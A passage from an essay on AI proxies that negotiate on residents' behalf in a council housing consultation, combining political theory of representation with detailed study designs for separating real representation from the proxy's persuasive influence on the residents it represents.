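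Critics have called this way of thinking a "normative dead end". If representatives help create the preferences they answer to, they could satisfy the people they represent by telling them what to want. Theories that justify an act by later approval faced the same difficulty.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Disch responds by examining the conditions in which people form their preferences instead of judging whether those preferences are correct. She asks who is likely to make claims on people's behalf, what material they draw on, whom they target, how they make the claims public and what chance others have to respond. She considers a system more legitimate the more it encourages citizens to reflect on how they formed their opinions.

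The depot consultation does badly on these questions even if six storeys is an excellent idea. The council chose the model used to represent every resident. The housing association could give its proxy a full planning file, while Ruth's proxy had only a ten-minute interview to work from. Each resident received a transcript privately and could respond only by clicking yes or no.

### A claim about Ruth

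Disch's question about claims fits Michael Saward's theory, in *The Representative Claim* (2006), that representation is a claim people make, not simply a fact that elections establish. In his scheme, a maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is related to a referent. For example, a member of parliament might present himself to voters as the embodiment of his constituency's interest. The object is that interest as he portrays it, and the referent is the actual people who live there.

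In the depot case, the council is the maker and the proxy is the subject. The object is a portrait of Ruth as a tenant who would accept a taller building in exchange for lower rents, and the referent is Ruth herself. The other proxies are the portrait's first audience, and they accept it by bargaining with Ruth's proxy. Ruth joins the audience only at disclosure, after everyone else has acted on the portrait.

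A critic in *Making representations*, an exchange about Saward's theory, argues that Saward doesn't need the referent, because people can dispute a claim by offering rival interpretations of the same object. That may be true of a nation or a social class, which nobody can interview. The argument is less convincing for a proxy with one principal, because the council could have asked Ruth about six storeys before the bargaining started and compared her answer with the portrait.

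Saward gives acceptance a much larger role than Pitkin does. He doubts that theorists can identify people's interests independently of the claims representatives make about them, so he wants the represented to have the final say. He considers a claim provisionally legitimate if there is evidence of "sufficient acceptance" by the appropriate constituency under "reasonable conditions of judgment".

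This is probably the best support in political theory for an endorse button, but only when the conditions are reasonable. Saward also asks whether whoever makes a claim appears independent of other interests, and a proxy supplied by the council to negotiate over the council's own plan may not appear so. "Sufficient" also changes its meaning when the constituency is one person. A member of parliament can have sufficient acceptance even if thousands of constituents disagree, and one careless voter hardly matters. Ruth is the whole constituency, so if she is careless, her endorsement is very weak evidence of acceptance.

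Thomas Fossen offers a compromise in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019). He separates acting for someone from portraying someone as something. A person can have wishes that a representative should respond to before anyone represents her, and still be partly shaped by how others portray her. We could apply this to Ruth one issue at a time. She had a clear wish about the parking, so the council should hold her proxy to it or demand a reason for departing from it. She had no view about the setback for the proxy to respect, and the proxy may have helped her form one.

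This would limit approval gained through persuasion to questions on which the principal had no settled view, but people seem easiest to influence on those questions.

### One principal and one voice

These theories of elected representation assume that voters hear from more than one side. If the councillor exaggerates how much the plan will lower rents, her opponent can contradict her and the local newspaper can check the figures. Her constituents can compare what she told each of them and vote her out if they decide she misled them.

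Ruth has much less to go on. Her transcript includes arguments on both sides, but they stop once the proxies agree on six storeys, and nobody then argues against the bargain itself. She reads the transcript once. No neighbour shares her proxy, so nobody else has a reason to check what it said about her. A proxy that misjudges what she will come to approve faces no election and may represent her again in the next consultation.

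The proxy also speaks in Ruth's name. A voter listening to the councillor knows that the councillor is another person with a career to think about, and can discount her arguments for that reason. Ruth may be less guarded when she reads an argument presented as her own. In choice-blindness experiments, people often defended opinions they mistakenly took to be theirs.

This comparison makes elections look somewhat better than they are, because the threat of losing office often fails to make politicians responsive. This is one reason Mansbridge puts more weight on choosing representatives who already share their constituents' aims. Such representatives still have to account for what they do. They can give their reasons without discussion, as a court does in a written judgment, or they and their constituents can question each other and find out whether they still agree.

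Ruth can read the transcript, but she can't use it to question the proxy. A proxy with one principal could discuss its decisions with her at length, which a councillor can't do with each of thousands of constituents, so proxies could do better than elected politicians in this respect. Ruth could ask why it gave up the parking and tell it that the reason was poor. The danger is that a model with an answer to every objection has many more chances to persuade her, and recent models have out-persuaded champion debaters in conversations of this kind.

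A defender of proxies can reply that the council could supply the missing opposition. It could give Ruth a second proxy, working from the same interview, to argue that the first one conceded too much. It could send her the best case for rejecting the bargain along with the transcript. Residents who agreed to publish their transcripts could compare them, and a local journalist could look for arguments that appeared in all of them. The council could also ask Ruth again a month later and let her replace her proxy. Mansbridge has similarly proposed that citizens question their elected representatives between elections as well as threatening to remove them.

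Rivals don't guarantee a real contest, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on governments that hold regular elections, generally without massive fraud, but harass their opponents and keep them out of the media. Two proxies that run on the same model, under instructions from the same council, might disagree about the number of storeys and both overlook the objection that would have changed Ruth's mind. A rival that the residents' group chose and instructed would make for a more convincing contest.

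Ruth also has to read what the rival writes, and she spent four minutes on the original transcript. In an election, voters who ignore the opposition's leaflets still get some protection from those who read them, because a damaging fact can become news. Ruth's transcript is private, so nobody else reads it for her. The opportunity to challenge it gives her little protection if she doesn't use it, unless the council publishes enough for others to raise the challenge.

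### Which approvals count

In the earlier example, every proxy accepted six storeys. Of the 100 residents, 40 would have accepted six storeys beforehand, and 70, including those 40, approved after reading their transcripts. Suppose the council now adds a real challenge, in which independent rival proxies argue against the bargain to every resident. Of the 70 who had approved, 17 change their minds and 53 still approve.

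| Residents | Number | Proxy matched their prior view | Approval survived the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted six storeys throughout | 35 | Yes | Yes |
| Accepted at first, then rejected it | 5 | Yes | No |
| Persuaded by the transcript, and stayed persuaded | 18 | No | Yes |
| Persuaded by the transcript, then rejected it | 12 | No | No |
| Never approved | 30 | No | No |

Someone who regards persuaded approval as a measurement error will say that the proxies represented 40 residents. The 18 who stayed persuaded may now hold a better opinion, but the proxies didn't get it from them. Someone who follows Disch or Saward could count the 53 residents whose approval lasted, although Disch assesses whole systems and doesn't offer a way to score individual cases. The two counts differ on 23 residents: the 5 who stopped supporting the plan and the 18 whom the transcripts lastingly persuaded.

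The council has the strongest reason to count 40 when it wants to know what residents think. If it reported 53 supporters, its own proxies would have created some of the public opinion it claimed to have discovered. A follower of Disch can answer, correctly, that the interviews and leaflets helped create the 40 too, so neither figure measures uninfluenced opinion. But the proxies didn't produce those earlier influences, so a proxy could not use them to improve its own score.

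The 53 is more relevant if the council wants to know whether residents accept the plan now and can defend that opinion against someone who disagrees. Using the 40 here would ignore the thought the 18 gave it and would count 5 people as supporters of a plan they now oppose.

Ruth's original yes would satisfy neither standard, because the council has no prior answer from her and gave her no rival to hear.

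## Study designs that separate representation from influence

Before the council uses proxies again, it needs to know how much a resident's endorsement reflects what the proxy knew about her and how much it reflects the transcript she has just read. It can test this by changing one thing at a time, such as whose proxy's transcript she reads, and checking whether her answer changes. It will need more than one comparison, because no single one rules out every other explanation.

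### Answers the transcript can't have influenced

The council can use a prior answer to count false acceptances only if the question covered the trade-off the proxy later faced. Asking Ruth "How many storeys would you accept?" doesn't reveal whether she would accept two more in exchange for lower rents. The designer therefore has to guess what the proxies will bargain over, and few would have guessed that Ruth would lose her parking to an entrance.

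Some people will change their answers for no particular reason, so the council needs an untreated retest as well. Ruth might also remember her first answer and reject the bargain to stay consistent. The council can check for this by asking only a random half of residents beforehand and comparing how often the two halves endorse the result.

Held-out questions avoid the problem of influence, but a proxy's score on them needs to be compared with a simpler method's score, as the digital twins' scores did. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers chose between random pairs of 67 proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. Six language models learned from some of the choices and predicted the rest. They tended to do better than a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing voters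 always pick the left-wing candidate's proposals and right-wing voters the right-wing candidate's. For the depot, a similar rule might assume that tenants want cheap flats and car owners want parking. If Ruth's proxy predicts her answers no better than that rule, the council didn't need to interview her to get that accuracy.

Held-out questions test only how accurate a proxy is. To test whether endorsement is evidence of accuracy, the council can check whether residents with more accurate proxies endorse them more often. If 85% of residents with very accurate proxies endorse them, and so do 83% of those with very inaccurate ones, a resident's endorsement is almost no evidence that the proxy was accurate.

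### Somebody else's proxy

Only Anthis and colleagues appear to have tried an other-person control with proxies, and their raters were simulated. A language model played 368 invented people, or personas. In each of 1,000 discussions, proxies for five personas drafted a policy of three to ten rules for governing swarms of AI agents. Each persona had separately named the rule it most wanted, and it then judged its own group's policy and that of a group it had not been in.

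| | Own group's policy | Another group's policy |
|---|---|---|
| How far it represented the persona's perspective (1 to 5) | 4.65 | 3.97 |
| Persona found its most-wanted rule | 90% | 69% |

The personas could tell the difference, but they were also easy to satisfy. A policy written without any input from the persona still received a rating of 3.97, almost three quarters of the way up the scale. Many of the 1,000 policies were alike. Human approval was required before a swarm took certain actions in 916 of them, so a persona that wanted such a rule could find it in almost any policy. Only 35 protected an agent from being penalised for reporting a problem, so the presence of that rule would be much better evidence that somebody had asked for it.

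A persona's failure to find its favourite rule tells us more about whose policy it was judging than a success does, as with Ruth's yes and no. Suppose we pick one of the 10,000 judgements at random without knowing whose policy it concerned. If the persona found its favourite rule, there is a 57% chance that it was judging its own group's policy (4,515 of 7,946). If it didn't, there is a 76% chance that it was judging another group's (1,569 of 2,054).

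In another simulation, Anthis and colleagues had each persona state its preferred budget before its proxy took part in a discussion. They then measured how closely the final budget matched that preference, without asking the persona for its opinion of the result. The similarity was 75 points out of 100 for the persona's own group and 69 for other groups working on the same topic. Being represented therefore brought the budget six points closer to what the persona wanted, but most of the similarity would have existed without representation.

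These figures can't stand in for human ones, because a language model playing a person may be more or less generous than the person would be, and the human rates haven't been measured. The comparison also concerns a whole group's policy, and each persona's proxy was one of five contributors to it.

The nearest human evidence comes from statements written for groups. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had 245 people in 50 groups criticise a draft by the Habermas Machine and then rank new statements, some of which the machine had written without access to the criticisms. People gave higher ranks to the statements that used their criticisms, although everyone had done the same work. When researchers secretly withheld some members' opinions from an earlier model that wrote consensus statements, those members were more likely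 to dissent. People can evidently tell, at least sometimes, whether their views were taken into account in a text. But neither result shows how often Ruth would approve of a stranger's proxy.

The answer would depend on which stranger's proxy the council showed Ruth. She would probably reject the proxy of a landlord from across town, and her own would look good by comparison. If the stranger were a tenant who agreed with her about everything, she ought to approve of both proxies.

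*Less Is Personal* (2026) tests short user profiles for personalised language models against several controls. Two of them replace a record in a person's profile, either with a similar record from another user or with a random user's record. A third replaces the whole profile, and a fourth keeps the person's own records but shuffles which action they took in which situation. According to the paper, these comparisons depend on how well the replacements match and don't isolate the effect of the user's identity.

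The council could adapt this idea by building a proxy with Ruth's street, job and rent but a neighbour's opinions. If she also approved of that proxy, she would probably be responding to the familiar details.

Ruth might also approve of both proxies because they wrote nearly the same thing. Using a wider range of models may not prevent this. Low and colleagues found that on HABERMOLT, opinions from proxies hosted elsewhere, which presumably ran on more varied models, were as similar to each other as opinions from the platform's own proxies. The council should therefore measure how much the two transcripts differ before it interprets a small gap in approval.

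### Picking one's own proxy

The council could also give Ruth four unlabelled transcripts and ask which came from her proxy. Vagueness would not help her identify the proxy's transcript, and she would have no label to defer to. She would be right a quarter of the time by guessing, so one correct pick means little, but she would guess correctly on three separate topics only once in 64 attempts on average.

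In a small school trial, *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), GPT-4 described 23 pupils' learning preferences from choices they had made between texts, and also wrote an opposite description of each pupil. When asked to pick between the two, 14 pupils chose their true description, which is consistent with chance. Just beforehand, 12 of the pupils had been shown texts tailored to their true description, and 9 of them picked it. The other 11 had been shown texts tailored to the opposite description, and 5 of them picked the true one. The difference could easily be luck, but it suggests that reading texts written for the wrong person could make a wrong description seem more familiar. The council should therefore use a topic on which Ruth hasn't already read her proxy's words.

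Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, asked 20 employees of one organisation to rank three unlabelled replies in each of ten workplace scenarios. A model had written one reply using a profile drawn from the person's work conversations, another using their self-ratings, and a third using no personal information. Overall, people preferred the first kind, though their preferences varied considerably between people and scenarios. For those replies, the model had also received excerpts from the person's conversations, so familiar details may partly explain the preference. None of the replies had been written to represent a colleague, so the experiment can't show whether people would have preferred their own to someone else's.

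The wording of the question also matters. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 people judged replies tailored to invented personas more appropriate than untailored ones 62% of the time, although nobody had tailored the replies to them. Ruth may likewise prefer a transcript simply because it is better, so the council should ask her "Which of these is yours?" rather than which one she prefers.

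Ruth could still answer correctly by recognizing her writing style or personal details rather than her positions. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with someone they knew and an impersonator, and relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts to try to tell them apart. The paper also cites research in which training a model on someone's messages captured their everyday style better, while looking up relevant messages worked better for their opinions and preferences. The proxy that sounds most like Ruth may therefore not be the one that best represents what she wants. An editor could rewrite all four transcripts in the same plain style and remove personal details, leaving only the positions and the reasons for them.

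Even then, Ruth may fail to identify an accurate proxy if her neighbours want the same things. Her failure shows that the proxy isn't distinctive, but the proxy may still represent her accurately.

### Planting mistakes

The council can measure the false acceptance rate by altering some statements to contradict residents' prior answers and counting how many of them residents endorse. The arithmetic used earlier for Ruth then turns an overall approval rate into an estimate of the proxy's accuracy:

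share accurate = (approval rate − false acceptance rate) ÷ (endorsement rate for accurate statements − false acceptance rate)

With Ruth's figures of 85% approval overall and 95% for accurate statements, a false acceptance rate of 50% would mean that about 78% of the proxy's statements were accurate (35/45).

This assumes that people accept planted mistakes as often as real ones. In the choice-blindness experiment with AI responses, Wu left out pairs in which the two responses were nearly identical. That makes sense when testing whether people notice a swap, but some of a proxy's mistakes are only a few words long. The council should plant mistakes like the ones proxies make, such as dropping a condition or inventing a reason.

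The council could instead use the proxy's real mistakes, as Sim and colleagues' resuscitation study did. This avoids deception but requires many statements. If proxies are wrong 5% of the time, 200 residents rating ten statements each will provide only about 100 mistakes. The council could also warn residents that it has altered some statements, but they would probably read more carefully than usual, so the study would underestimate how often residents endorse wrong statements in ordinary use.

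### Labels, opponents and delays

To measure how much the label "your proxy" adds to approval, the council could randomly choose both whose transcript a resident reads and whose name is on it. The approval rates below are invented.

| Transcript written by | Labelled "your proxy" | Labelled "a neighbour's proxy" |
|---|---|---|
| The resident's own proxy | 85% | 70% |
| A neighbour's proxy | 75% | 60% |

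The label adds 15 points to approval, while having the right proxy adds 10. A council that saw only the 85% approval might have credited all of it to the proxy.

Half of these labels are false, and some residents may not believe them. It would be more honest to tell a random half of residents whose transcript they are reading and tell the others nothing, although the comparison would be less exact because the others will guess whose it is.

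Showing residents the best case against the bargain alongside the transcript tests whether their approval depends on not having heard that case. But the opposing case can influence people too. A good advocate could talk Ruth out of a view she has held for years, even if her proxy stated it correctly. The council should therefore also show the case to some residents who haven't read a transcript. If it turns them against the bargain just as often, the loss of approval mostly reflects the advocate's skill.

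Asking again a month later reduces the effects of politeness and of a figure the resident has just read. It doesn't rule out lasting influence, since people kept some of their swapped opinions for at least a week. Residents will also have read the news and talked to each other in the meantime, so a comparison group without transcripts has to answer on the same dates.

### Two incompatible bargains

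Researchers can measure one kind of influence without recording people's answers beforehand. Suppose Plan A is a taller building with a larger share of low-rent flats and no street parking, while Plan B keeps all the parking. Researchers toss a coin to decide whether each resident reads a transcript in which her proxy accepted A or one in which it accepted B. Among residents who read that their proxy accepted A, 80% endorse that choice. The figure for B is 60%.

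Every resident has an answer she would give if shown A and another she would give if shown B, though we see only one of them. Because a coin decided who saw what, the two halves should be alike. We can therefore estimate that 80 of every 100 residents would endorse A if shown it, and 60 would endorse B. That makes 140 endorsements among 100 people, so at least 40 people must be willing to give both:

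0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4

At least 40% of residents would endorse whichever plan they were shown. The figure could be as high as 60%, if everyone who would endorse B would also endorse A.

The calculation assumes that the assignment was random, that both halves answered the same question, and that people didn't drop out of the two halves for different reasons. It also assumes that a resident's answer doesn't depend on what her neighbours read, which would fail if they compared transcripts. The groups must also be fairly large. With 500 people in each half, the 40% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

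The meaning of the 40% depends on the question. A resident who finds both plans tolerable can reasonably endorse both. But if the question was whether she had preferred the plan to the other one before reading the transcript, she can't truthfully say yes both times, so at least 40% of residents would accept a false account of their earlier preference from one transcript or the other.

The bound doesn't show who these residents are or why they would agree. Persuasion, deference, anchoring and careless reading could all produce the same figure. A low result doesn't prove good representation either. If 55% endorsed A and 40% endorsed B, the total would be below 100%, so anywhere from 0% to 40% could endorse both.

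Researchers can produce the two transcripts without fabricating either by running each proxy against tougher and softer opponents until one negotiation ends in A and another in B. If some proxies never accept B, researchers have to exclude their principals, and the result then applies only to people whose proxies can be led to accept either outcome.

### A complete study

A study with 2,000 residents could combine most of these controls. Researchers would assign 400 at random to each of five groups:

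| Group | What the resident reads | What she knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Own proxy, told | Her own proxy's transcript | That it is her own proxy's |
| Own proxy, not told | Her own proxy's transcript | That it may be hers or a neighbour's |
| Neighbour's proxy, told | A similar neighbour's transcript | That it is a neighbour's |
| Neighbour's proxy, not told | A similar neighbour's transcript | That it may be hers or a neighbour's |
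| No transcript | An article on another subject | Not applicable |

The study would run in this order:

1. Every resident has a ten-minute interview with a chatbot, which doesn't mention either plan.
2. Residents and their proxies separately answer ten held-out questions about planning.
3. Half of the residents who will read a transcript, and everyone who won't, answer a prior question: "Which plan would you rather the council built?" They can choose A, B, either, neither or "I have no view".
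4. The proxies bargain until each has one transcript ending in A and one ending in B. An editor gives all the transcripts the same plain style and removes personal details.
5. A week after the interview, each resident in the four transcript groups reads one transcript, with a coin toss deciding between A and B, and answers the questions below.
6. Half of each transcript group then reads a case against the plan in their transcript, written by a residents' association. Half of the no-transcript group reads a case against A or B. Everyone answers the question from step 3.
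7. A month later, everyone answers that question again. They then try to pick out their own proxy on a new topic, and look for planted mistakes after a warning that there are some. Finally, the researchers explain the whole design.

After reading the transcript, residents would first answer "Would you be happy for this proxy to have accepted this plan on your behalf?" The wording works for both their own proxy and a neighbour's. They would then answer a factual question, "Does the plan keep the street parking?", to identify people who missed the concession.

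A new page then describes both plans and gives a sentence such as "I would rather have Plan A than Plan B", which names the plan from the transcript first. Residents respond to two statements about that sentence, shown in random order: "This was my view before I read the transcript" and "This is my view now". They can answer each with yes, no, "no view" or "I'm not sure".

People can't always say what their view was. One of Fell's participants opposed automated control of appliances until he read his agent's answer, and then realised that what he minded was control by a third party. He could honestly have said that this had been his view all along, or that he had just formed it. A comment box would help with cases like his.

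The main results could be read as follows.

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Residents who aren't told whose proxy it is approve of their own more than a neighbour's | The transcript reflects something particular to them |
| Residents approve of their own proxy more only when they know it is theirs | The label explains the difference |
| Endorsements of A and B add up to well over 100% | Many residents would approve either plan if shown it |
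| Residents who had chosen B now say that A was their view before | Their memory can't replace a recorded answer |
| Residents say A is a new view, and keep it after the opposing case and the month | The transcript probably changed their minds, which may satisfy a considered-view standard |
| Approval is no higher among residents whose proxies did well on held-out questions | Approval doesn't track accuracy |
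| Many who approve believe the parking stays | They didn't know what they were approving |

Suppose three quarters of residents chose A beforehand and the rest chose B, and that they endorse 90% of the transcripts that match their choice and 50% of those that don't. The totals would be the same as before, with 80% endorsing A and 60% endorsing B. Because the coin makes half the transcripts match, only 64% of the endorsed transcripts (90/140) would match the resident's choice. If residents endorsed only 10% of the mismatched transcripts, the totals would be 70% for A and 30% for B, and 90% of the endorsed transcripts would match, so the council could put considerable trust in an endorsement.

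Some comparisons would be less precise because only 200 residents would read about each plan while knowing that the proxy was their own. The 40% bound for that group would have a margin of error of about nine points.

### What the study would cost

Recording a prior answer may make residents less open to changing their minds. The study can detect this because half of the transcript readers don't record one. If it does, the false acceptance rate among those who recorded an answer will underestimate the rate among residents who are simply sent a transcript.

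The design avoids false labels, but it shows people one bargain while withholding another that their proxy also accepted. Some residents may change their minds because of which bargain they were shown, and they won't learn this for a month. Explaining the design earlier would be kinder but would bias answers to the final question. At the end, researchers should show each resident both transcripts and her own earlier answers, because telling people about an influence may not undo it.

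The council also can't easily run the study on a real decision, because it can't build both plans or let a coin toss determine what residents believe their proxies agreed to. If residents know that nothing depends on their answers, they may read less carefully than Ruth would with her parking at risk, and the measured false acceptance rate could be too high. The rate may also change with a new model or a longer transcript, so the council would have to remeasure it periodically.

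Residents who say they have no view are harder to assess, because the council can't count either plan as matching their view. The coin toss still works for them. If 80% endorse A when shown A and 80% endorse B when shown B, at least 60% would endorse whichever plan they were shown. Their proxies would have very little to represent on that question and should probably ask them before agreeing to anything, even though asking would take up some of the time the proxies were meant to save.
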